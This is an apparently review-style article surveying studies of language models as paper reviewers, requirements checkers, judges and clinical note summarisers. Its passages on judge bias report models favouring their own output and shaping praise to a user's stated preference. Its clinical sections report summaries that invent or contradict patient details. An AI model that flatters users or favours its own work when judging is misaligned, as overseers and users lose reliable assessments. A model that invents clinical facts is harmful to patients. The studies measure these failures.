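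The totals also mix errors of very different importance. The subtle general errors include typos such as "affect" for "effect", which a good referee might notice and not mention. But importance does not explain the gaps between systems, since they ranked in nearly the same order at every level of severity. The strongest found 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

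The researchers also had the systems review clean copies. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were clearly wrong, except for two small open models. In machine learning, the three single models with detailed instructions had the highest rates of clearly wrong flags among the commercial systems, at 11.5–22.7%. Comments on mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics comments were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of comments on general issues.

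These false-flag figures are less reliable than the detection rates. A panel of three models judged whether each review had found a planted error, and their votes correlated at 0.90 or higher because they had a record of the error to check against. They had no such record for complaints about clean papers. Their votes on general complaints correlated at only 0.32–0.58, and the false-flag rates exclude flags that the panel found ambiguous.

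### Reviews that do not react to a broken argument

An error-finding test tells the model what to look for, or at least counts only the errors the model names. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether a broken argument has any effect on an ordinary review. They treated a paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding, and then they broke one link. For example, one paper reported that its system "outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods", and they changed this to a claim that the system outperformed all existing models, which the experiments had not tested. In another altered copy, they lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 but kept the conclusion drawn from it.

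A reader can detect most of these faults from the paper alone, without knowing the field's literature. Finding them is therefore a better test of reading than spotting an incorrect formula, which a model may recognise from memory.

For comparison, the researchers made harmless edits to the same 133 papers. They switched sentences between active and passive, changed American spellings to British ones, added small language errors, or moved tables and captions. In all there were 391 copies with broken reasoning and 540 with harmless changes. If a reviewing system reads the argument, the broken copies should get lower scores, fewer positive comments and more comments about soundness. To rank the systems, the researchers computed

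*z* = |mean effect of broken reasoning − mean effect of harmless edits| / *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the effects of the harmless edits, and averaged *z* over the three measures. The highest value was 0.126. None of the systems, which ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to spelling and layout.

Finding no effect may only mean that the measurements are too crude. To check this, the researchers constructed artificial reviews that mentioned the planted fault and gave a slightly lower score. These scored 1.702, and the difference was significant on all three measures, so the test can detect when a reviewer notices a fault. It is less certain that the planted faults were real faults, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them. Human annotators agreed that about 90% of the edits they checked made the paper less sound,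 but they disagreed fairly often about borderline cases, such as adding the word "significant".

The harmless edits changed the reviews a good deal. The researchers compared the review of the original with the review of a harmlessly edited copy, and divided the number of points they shared by the number of distinct points in both. This overlap was between 0.27 and 0.57, so at least four in ten points appeared in only one review. The lowest figure comes from a system that ran at its default settings, so chance may account for some of the difference there, but the researchers set the temperature of the general-purpose models to zero.

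Later systems name some of the same faults. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model to log each claim as it reads and later mark it as supported, weak or invalid. The model's final reviews identified 27% of the planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best rival system. The 27% is the share of planted errors that the reviews named, while the 2025 study measured average changes in a review, so the figure does not show how much newer models have improved.

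Models can find more errors when they are told to check for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and confirmed that each could be detected from the manuscript. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for a normal review. They found 22.2% when the prompt also told them to compare the numbers in the abstract with the tables and the claims about figures with the images. Both models are older than those in the twelve-system benchmark, so their low rates don't show how well GPT-5.5 would do, but the gain from adding one instruction is similar to the gains in that benchmark.

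Pixtral Large found about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". That claim contradicts itself within a few words, because results with *p* above 0.05 do not normally count as significant. Neither model found any case in which the researcher had reversed a trend, for example by writing that accuracy degrades with depth when the tables showed it improving. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare a sentence with evidence pages away.

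### Real errors in published papers

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes authors make. Bianchi and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. One call to the model listed possible errors in a paper, and a second checked each one and discarded any that did not seem to be real errors. Both calls had instructions to ignore matters of opinion, such as novelty and writing quality.

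The researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. Most were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typo in a formula, but human checkers judged that 86 might affect the results or mislead readers. One paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The model had no search tool, so the true size must have come from its training. Another paper included a proof that inferred that two graphs had the same end points because a combined summary of their features was equal, which does not follow.

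To measure how many mistakes the checker missed, which precision does not show, the researchers planted 90 errors in five of their own papers. GPT-5 found 60.0% of them. It did best on mathematics, at 66.7%, and worst on cross-references, at 53.8%. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper. Filters had removed easy errors from *FLAWS*, and the checking procedures also differed, so neither figure is a general detection rate for GPT-5.

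The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If its measured precision and detection rate held throughout, about 3.9 of these would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes. The last figure is rough because the precision comes only from papers with at least one apparently serious mistake, and the detection rate comes from artificial mistakes.

The high precision is compatible with the poor results elsewhere, because a checker that reports only the mistakes it can confirm will usually be right even if it misses many others. A researcher who uses it on a draft before submission loses little time reading five comments. An editor who takes a short list of comments as evidence that the rest of a paper is sound runs a much greater risk, because the checker missed two in five planted errors.

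### Engineering requirements

A requirement states what a system must do or a property it must have. Engineers design, build and test against requirements, so a fault missed at the requirements stage can be very expensive later. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fixing one costs about 8 times as much during design and more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in use.

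Researchers gave ten models 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, along with a description of the problem and how astronauts would use the arm. The models judged each requirement against seven criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE): necessary, appropriate in its level of detail, unambiguous, complete, singular (it states only one thing), correct and conforming to the agreed style. Each requirement had a box for each criterion, plus boxes for "no issues" and "unsure", which made nine per requirement and 117 in all. Three of the researchers had agreed on the right answers, and about 26% of the boxes contained a fault. People had written the requirements for a NASA design competition, and nobody planted the faults.

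Each model did the task 100 times. The first two columns of figures below give medians for six of the ten models. The last two show a hypothetical case in which an engineer checks 100 requirements against one criterion and 20 of them fail it.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47% | 24% | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 27% | 20% | 5 | 16 |
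| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 27% | 20% | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 40% | 26% | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 30% | 25% | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 33% | 11% | 7 | 9 |

The paper's summary attributes 47% detection and 11% false alarms to a single model, which would mean about 9 true and 9 false flags in the illustration. According to the detailed results, however, the 47% belongs to GPT-5 and the 11% to Claude Opus 4.7, and no model achieved both. With GPT-5, the engineer would find 9 of the 20 faulty requirements but would have to check 28 flags. With Opus 4.7, the engineer would have only 16 flags to check but would miss 13 faulty requirements.

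Even with an 11% false-alarm rate, false flags can outnumber true ones, because sound items usually outnumber faulty ones. If only five of the 100 requirements were faulty, Opus 4.7 would produce about two true flags and ten false ones. The rate also applies to each criterion separately. If a sound requirement had an independent 11% chance of a false alarm on each of seven criteria, it would get at least one false flag 56% of the time (1 − 0.89⁷).

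GPT-5 found more faults than any of its three successors. Results also varied so widely between runs of the same model that an engineer who runs the check once cannot tell whether that run found many of the faults or few. Opus 4.7 found between 13% and 50% of the faults, and GPT-5.4 found between 20% and 50% even at a temperature of zero, which people often assume makes a model give the same answer every time.

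Opus 4.7 missed the necessity fault in all 100 runs and typically missed 89% of the correctness faults. For the other five criteria, the median share missed was 50%. The published percentages imply that some of these rates are based on very few faults. They are consistent with nine correctness faults among the 13 requirements but only one necessity fault, so the model's failure to find it is weak evidence about how well it finds necessity faults in general. The correctness result is stronger because the model never found more than one of the nine faults.

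A requirement is correct here if it accurately represents the need behind it. To take an invented example, "The arm shall lift 5 kg" is clear, complete and well phrased, but it is incorrect if the mission involves a 10 kg load, and nothing in the sentence shows this. Ambiguity and style are easier to judge from the sentence alone, and Opus 4.7 flagged problems with them more often. It wrongly flagged a median of 33% of the sound items for ambiguity and 67% for style, though the second figure appears to rest on only three items.

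Shefa and colleagues repeated the test on 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. Students without training in systems engineering had written them in 20 minutes. GPT-5's detection rate rose to 61% and its false-alarm rate fell to about 3%. This set had more faults, and they were more obvious. A tool that does well in a trial on poor requirements may therefore do much worse on the careful ones a team intends to build from.

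All these results come from a basic prompt with no worked examples. The detailed instructions in the twelve-system benchmark raised some models' scores by 25 points or more, so a better prompt might help with requirements too.

### Cues that sway a model judge

Surface cues can also mislead a judge, even when they are related to quality. A longer answer often contains more information, and a paper from a famous laboratory may well be better than average. Researchers test whether a judge relies on such cues by, for example, padding an answer with repetition or replacing the names on a paper.

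Queen and Zou found in their retest that judges' preference for longer answers has weakened in newer models but not disappeared. A long answer is therefore still likely to have some advantage over a short one.

**Stated authority.** Xi and colleagues cite 2024 research that found models favoured papers by well-known authors. Alharbi tested for this effect by presenting the same manuscripts with no authors, with authors at highly ranked universities, or with authors at invented institutions with modest names. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores out of ten were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral Large's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The names did not affect how well the models detected planted errors either.

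This is good news, but the two models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average score of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models read only the text, their averages for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2. Because they gave nearly every paper about a 7, they had little room to show favouritism. The study shows that prestige did not sway these two models, but models that are better at telling good papers from bad would need to be tested separately.

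When Alharbi supplied a paper's figures along with its text, Qwen2.5-VL's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points for both accepted and rejected papers, and Pixtral Large's rose by 0.1 to 0.2. Yet both models found fewer of the planted errors with the figures than without them, and neither reliably checked an error against the figure that contradicted it. This suggests that the higher scores did not come from a closer look at the evidence. The presence of figures may have acted as a sign of quality, though the information in them could also have raised the scores. Half of the reviews that the models wrote without the figures described figures anyway, even though the models could answer "not assessable". Asadi and colleagues produced the same kind of mirage by leaving out X-rays.

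Earlier models preferred abstracts written by AI to those written by people, but newer models do not. Queen and Zou class this finding as expired, and their trend line has reversed direction.

**Self-preference.** In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models recognise their own output and rate it more highly. This may be a preference for familiar text, since text to which a model assigns high probability is also likely to resemble what it would write. Queen and Zou found that this preference has become stronger. The problem is also growing in practice, because a model that reviews papers will increasingly read sentences it helped to write.

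How much this matters depends on what the judge has to decide. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether each review had found a planted error, and some of those reviews came from models by the same companies. For each reviewer they computed

Δ = detection rate according to the same company's judge − mean rate according to the other two.

Favouritism would make Δ positive. Its average over eight reviewers was −1.4 points in astrophysics and −0.2 in machine learning. These judges had a record of the planted error and only had to look for it in the review. A judge choosing the better of two reviews has no such record, and style preferences influence it much more. If the requirements for a good answer can be listed in advance, a model can judge against that list with less risk of bias.

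**The user's opinion.** Queen and Zou also found that models' praise follows a user's stated preference more strongly than it did when researchers first described the effect. A writer who tells the model which of two drafts they prefer should therefore give less weight to its agreement. Of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three have persisted or strengthened, and these concern who wrote the text and what the user wants to hear. Older papers therefore now overstate most of the biases they report.

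### Misleading cues and missing expertise

A judge may miss a fault because it lacks the knowledge that the task requires, not because it followed a cue. In that case, better knowledge would help, but removing the cue would not.

Citations are a good example. To find out that a paper misreports its source, a reviewer must know what the source says. Skepthical downloads the cited papers and reads them, and in astrophysics it caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning the advantage vanished. Skepthical caught 53.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, working from memory with detailed instructions, each caught 57.8%. Some of the machine-learning errors required only general knowledge of the field, such as who invented a well-known method, and the models also seem to know that literature better. This pattern points to missing knowledge.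 A preference for confident wording, say, would not depend on the subject in this way. (It is a separate failure from inventing a reference, since here the cited paper exists.)

In other cases the model had the means to find the error but did not use them. Claude Code, an agent that can open files and run programs, used the same Claude model for both kinds of request. With the one-sentence request, it ran no calculations and found 42.2% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and found 91.1%. But it never downloaded a cited paper in those runs, though it could have, which helps explain why it caught only 26.7% of the citation errors. The model had not done the checking in these cases, so neither a surface cue nor a lack of expertise is the obvious explanation for the misses.

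Dycke and Gurevych used faults that take little outside knowledge to detect, and the faults still did not affect the models' reviews. They suggest that models looked better in earlier tests because many of the errors could be caught by recall. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors in withdrawn papers, but a model can spot a wrong version of a standard formula without following the paper's argument. Harmless edits also changed the reviews, so Dycke and Gurevych infer that the models rely on superficial heuristics. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect, because the edits show that wording affects what a review contains but not that any particular wording made a model overlook the fault. Dycke and Gurevych leave open whether the models failed to find the relevant passages or found them and failed to see the contradiction.

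The missed requirements also have more than one possible explanation. Shefa and colleagues attribute them to a lack of engineering judgement and of wider understanding of the situation. But the models had a description of the mission, so they may have had the facts needed to find some of the faults. Researchers could test these explanations by putting the relevant fact next to the requirement, such as the weight of the load beside the sentence about lifting. If the model then finds the fault, it had the judgement but failed to connect the two texts. If it still approves the requirement, rewriting the sentence in plainer or clumsier language would show whether the tidy phrasing made it look correct.

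## How accurately do models summarise clinical records?

Doctors and therapists increasingly use language models to draft visit notes and discharge summaries. A fluent summary can contain a serious error that isn't apparent from its wording. To find it, a reader has to check the source, which may be a recorded conversation, a single note or weeks of hospital records.

### Why records are hard to summarise

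Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a clinical sentence. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) describes a note that recorded a negative HINTS exam, a set of eye tests that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. The model's summary gave the result as positive. "Left" and "right" cause similar errors, because a sentence about a blocked artery reads equally well with either word.

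Records also mention people other than the patient. "No history of diabetes; father had diabetes" is a simple case, but in a long conversation a program may have to work out who takes which medicine. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that one draft note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

Models can also report outdated information. Clinicians often copy text from one day's note into the next, so an outdated statement can appear more often than the one that replaced it. Repetition usually suggests that something matters, so it is a misleading surface cue here. In one of the emergency records, the final decision was that the patient was safe to go home, but GPT-4 reported an earlier plan to follow up on laboratory results and psychiatric advice. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*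 (2026) lists the same kind of error for recorded conversations, where a draft may keep a statement that the speaker later corrected.

### Errors in notes from recorded consultations

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to produce 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, most of them mock. They tried 18 set-ups on 25 transcripts each, changing the prompt or the processing steps. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

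They sorted hallucinations into four types. The examples below are invented.

| Type | What the model does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States something the transcript does not contain | "Chest X-ray arranged", when nobody mentioned one | 82 |
| Negation | Negates a relevant fact | "No drug allergies", for a patient allergic to penicillin | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes unrelated topics | "Takes ibuprofen for asthma", when it is for back pain | 33 |
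| Causality | Supplies a cause that nobody gave | "Headaches due to stress", when the patient only mentioned both | 20 |

Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. They also graded the possible consequences of major errors on a five-step scale borrowed from medical device safety: minor (inconvenience or a quickly healing injury), significant, considerable, major (such as one patient's death) and catastrophic (death or permanent disability of several patients). They combined this grade with an estimate of how often the error would occur.

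Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of these were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained something relevant that the note left out, and 286 of these omissions were major.

The set-ups behind these averages performed very differently. In one, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine for a structured prompt without the extraction step, and accounted for more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. One of the best set-ups produced three hallucinations, two of them major, and 54 omissions, all minor.

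All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a product for this task. They also refined their prompts on the same transcripts they used for scoring, so the best results may not carry over to new consultations.

### Summaries of hospital records

GPT-4 did worse on real records. Williams and colleagues randomly chose 100 emergency visits at a San Francisco hospital and asked the model to summarise the doctor's note from each, typically about 800 words long. Emergency medicine residents found invented information in 42% of the summaries, statements that contradicted the note in 10%, and omissions of relevant information in 47%. A third of the summaries had no errors.

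Fifteen of the 48 invented details were artefacts, because they filled gaps left by software that had removed identifying details from the notes before the study. Many of the others concerned what the patient should do next. GPT-4 added specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged in 11 cases, and advice on when to return to hospital in seven. Discharge summaries usually contain such lines, so the model may have been following a familiar template, though the researchers did not vary the notes to test this.

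Outdated information was the main problem in AI-drafted rehabilitation discharge summaries at a hospital in Kyoto. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) reports a check of 11 drafts from a commercial service whose vendor does not disclose the underlying model. The check found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one major omission. Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error. Twelve of the hallucinations were contextual, typically an old measurement or level of assistance presented as current. Six were fabrications, such as a disease the patient did not have, and five of those were major.

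The sample is very small, and two patients account for eight of the hallucinations. Therapists corrected every draft before using it. Even with this checking, the median time to finish a summary fell from 23 minutes to 10.

Smaller models often got anatomy wrong. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, trained open models on 1,900 German reports on thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors remove a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. Radiologists then checked summaries of another 100 reports by the four best models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. The wrong side of the body made up 44.7% of the hallucinations and the wrong vessel 30.7%.

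The models also often left out information. Depending on the model, 36–46% of summaries did not give the side. In the 53 reports with important additional information, such as a complication, the models omitted it 62–75% of the time. They may have learned some of this from the training data, where the radiologists' own summaries were sometimes incomplete.

### Ambient scribes

An *ambient scribe* is a program that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note. It can mishear a word, attribute it to the wrong speaker or draw a false conclusion from it. One clinician told TechTarget that a scribe had recorded a patient as a vegetarian after she said she could try to eat more meat for protein.

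*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes with 11 scripts based on real visits. A researcher played the patient and a medical resident played the doctor. The 44 resulting notes contained 127 errors, and 31 notes (70%) had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

Doctors found fewer faults in everyday use. In a trial that Taylor and colleagues ran in University of California clinics in summer 2024, 31 volunteer physicians rated 356 draft notes on their own patients. They found omissions in 18% of drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%, while 9.3% misattributed or wrongly included something from the conversation, as with the spouse's medication. About a third of the drafts had some fault, less than half the share in the simulation. But the physicians relied on memory, typically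 about four hours after the visit, and may have forgotten details that the draft left out.

Government testing in Canada produced worse results. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 approved AI scribes on two simulated consultations. All 20 had accuracy problems. According to the audit, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Two consultations can show that errors are widespread among products, but are too few to show how often a given product makes them. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) also reports the consultant Will Falk's objection that the tests were several years old and that better systems had since appeared.

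Users still report errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Many reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, or when the patient had a complicated history.

Better input may prevent some omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that received video as well as sound during simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong, and only 10 of these errors were omissions. In one of the other 36, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

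### Do clinicians make fewer errors?

Clinicians' notes also contain errors, so a hospital needs to know whether a model makes more errors than its staff. Most of the studies above did not compare the two. Asgari and colleagues cite 2022 research by Moramarco and colleagues, who found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The set-up with three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes did much better, averaging 0.12 and 2.2 per note. But this compares one of the best of 18 set-ups with people in a different study. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, the notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

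*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison at an Indian hospital. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write discharge summaries for 401 newborns who had been in intensive care. They scored these summaries and the clinicians' own against the full records, using a checklist of 72 possible fields.

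| Error | Model's summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1,010 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported statement | 31 | 54 |
| Contradiction of the record | 43 | 112 |

GPT-4o-mini appears far more accurate than the clinicians, but it also did the scoring, and models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. Clinicians designed the checklist but did not rate the summaries. Singh and colleagues had also revised the model's prompts over 15 rounds to reduce the omissions their scoring found, and the clinicians had no such help. Vital signs account for 1,032 of the clinicians' omissions, including blood pressure readings that a doctor might reasonably leave out of a discharge summary. The paper also reports conflicting hallucination scores. In the results, the model is better than the clinicians at avoiding hallucinations (0.95 against 0.78), but in the discussion it is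 worse (0.69 against 0.74).

Human raters reached the opposite result for ambient AI scribes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians (UW Medicine, 2026). Raters who did not know who had written each note scored the scribes' notes lower than the clinicians' for all five visits. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accented speech, background noise or masked speakers (NEJM Clinician).

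Smaller comparisons have produced mixed results. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's scored 4.52. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, and were more thorough but slightly less accurate.

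Working conditions may explain part of this disagreement. The clinicians in Reddy's study wrote notes from recordings, without the pressures of a normal clinic, while those in the newborn and outpatient comparisons wrote theirs during routine care. A model may therefore compare better with a busy doctor than with one who has time to be careful.

### Why the rates differ so widely

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for research on how models summarise clinical records, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The five main studies of summaries described here also differ widely in what they counted.

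| Study | Model | Sample | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 450 notes | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 summaries | 42% of summaries, plus 10% with contradictions | 47% of summaries |
| Nakano and Imura | Undisclosed | 11 summaries | 19 in total | 1 in total |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Four small open models | 100 summaries per model | 23–25% of summaries | 36–46% of summaries lacked the side |
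| Singh and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 401 summaries | 74 fields, including contradictions | 1,010 fields |

The unit alone can turn a tiny rate into a large one. Asgari's notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

That is close to the 42% in the emergency study. The true share is probably lower than 35%, because the hallucinations were concentrated in certain set-ups, but the two studies still differ much less than their headline figures do. Asgari's omission rate looks small for a similar reason, because its denominator is every sentence in the conversation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. The average was 3.8 omissions per note.

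A rate per field can mislead in the same way. Singh and colleagues report 3.5 omissions per 100 fields for the model, but they divide by all 72 fields for every baby. Many of these fields cover conditions that most of the babies did not have, and only about a tenth of the fields could be scored for both summaries.

Hallucination counts also depend on how each study defines the term. Williams and colleagues count a detail as a hallucination only if the correct value is missing from the note, and otherwise call it an inaccuracy. Eminovic and colleagues also use a narrow definition. Fifty-six of the summaries by Gemma 2, one of their models, included the number of times the doctors had passed the catheter through the vessel. Radiologists judged 33 of these statements not completely correct, but the study counts only two as hallucinations. The method of checking can matter just as much. Nakano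 and Imura compared each statement in a draft with the record, which works well for finding inventions but can easily miss omissions. This may be why they found only one omission.

The emergency study compares models more directly, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised the same 100 notes. Hallucinations appeared in 64% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 42% of GPT-4's, and inaccuracies in 36% and 10%. Omissions barely changed, at 50% and 47%. All the named models in the table date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are not fair estimates for the leading models of late 2026. Studies of medical uses also rarely test models in real clinical practice. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, found that only nine of 78 had done so.

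### Do omissions or inventions cause more harm?

Omissions did more potential harm in total than hallucinations in the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, because they were much more common. For every 100 notes, there were about 64 major omissions and 19 major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more dangerous, which is true of a single error, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions.

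The totals were closer in the California clinics. Physicians judged that nine of the 41 hallucinations and seven of the 64 omissions carried a risk of serious harm. One serious hallucination was a false statement that the patient had diabetes. One of the most serious omissions was a CT scan that the doctor had discussed with the patient.

Severity followed the opposite pattern in the emergency study, where an emergency physician scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. The average was 0.67 for omissions, 0.42 for invented details and 0.70 for statements that contradicted the note. The worst single error, however, was an invention. GPT-4 filled a gap left by the removal of identifying details and attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Two omissions also had the potential for permanent harm. One was that staff had activated the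 hospital's emergency stroke response, and the other was an eye pressure measurement.

Harm also depends on whether someone corrects the draft. Biro and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because a doctor has to remember what is missing but can recognise a false statement on the page. The doctor still has to read the draft to do so. In the California trial, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. Some of these drafts may have needed no changes, and the figure does not show how carefully anyone read them.

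Sometimes a single sentence combines both errors. One of the thrombectomy reports described bleeding during the procedure that later stopped by itself. All four models left out the bleeding and wrote that there had been no complications. A doctor who noticed that a summary didn't mention complications might have checked the full report, but the false statement gave them no reason to.

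## Can models judge clinical notes and medical evidence?

A hospital can have a second model check a drafted note before a doctor signs it, and a busy doctor can ask a model how convincing a trial is. When the model's judgement is wrong, the remedy depends on whether it lacked a medical fact, followed a surface cue, or accepted a false statement in the prompt and reasoned correctly from it.

### Errors planted in clinical notes

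*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 short clinical texts, each either correct or with one planted error. In one of them, a four-year-old boy has repeated bacterial infections and no detectable antibodies, and two of his mother's brothers died after similar illnesses. The diagnosis given is common variable immunodeficiency, but the deaths on the mother's side point to X-linked agammaglobulinaemia, an inherited disease that mostly affects boys. Nothing in the wording of the faulty sentence reveals the error, so a reviewer has to know both diseases to catch it.

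Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, with either the correct answer or a wrong one written into the case. Another 488 are real notes from hospitals in Washington State. Medical students changed a term in half of these notes, and each change had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. The table shows how often each reviewer correctly decided whether a text contained an error. A reviewer who flagged every text would be right 51% of the time. The doctors judged only 569 of the 925 test texts, so the comparison with them is approximate.

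| Reviewer | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 72.9% | 57.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Grok 4 | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
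| GPT-5, improved prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

With the original prompt, the 2025 models did no better than those of 2024. Models with similar overall scores also erred in opposite directions. The published results imply that o1-preview found 95% of the errors but also flagged 62% of the correct texts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 63% of the errors and flagged 22% of the correct texts.

Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did worse on the hospital notes because they were private, whereas the exam cases were public and the model may have been trained on them. That cannot be the whole explanation, since both Claude models did better on the hospital notes.

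An automatic procedure produced the improved prompt. GPT-5 checked batches of training texts, compared its mistakes with the correct answers, and rewrote the instructions. The procedure kept versions that did best on at least some texts in a separate set. The original instructions didn't specify how sure the model should be before flagging an error, and with them the open model Qwen3-32B flagged 76.2% of the correct exam-based texts. The new instructions told the model not to flag reasonable alternatives and included some medical facts, such as which bacterium usually infects the valves on the right side of the heart.

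After the change, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B raised far fewer false alarms and found slightly fewer errors. If the added facts explained most of the improvement, the models should also have found more errors. Much of the original failure therefore came from a tendency to find fault, not from missing knowledge. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4.1, which often flagged and rewrote correct sentences. Asking a model to look for an error may have the same effect as phrasing a question as a riddle, which led models to find tricks in questions that had none. Testing this would require asking about the same texts without suggesting an error.

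A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. One text describes a tired woman with heartburn and low haemoglobin. The planted error was a stool test where the reference answer called for an endoscopy. GPT-4 lowered her recorded pulse from 120 to 100 beats per minute instead, a change that nothing in the text supports, yet the verdict "contains an error" still counted as correct. (The item is debatable, since one of the two doctors found nothing wrong with it.)

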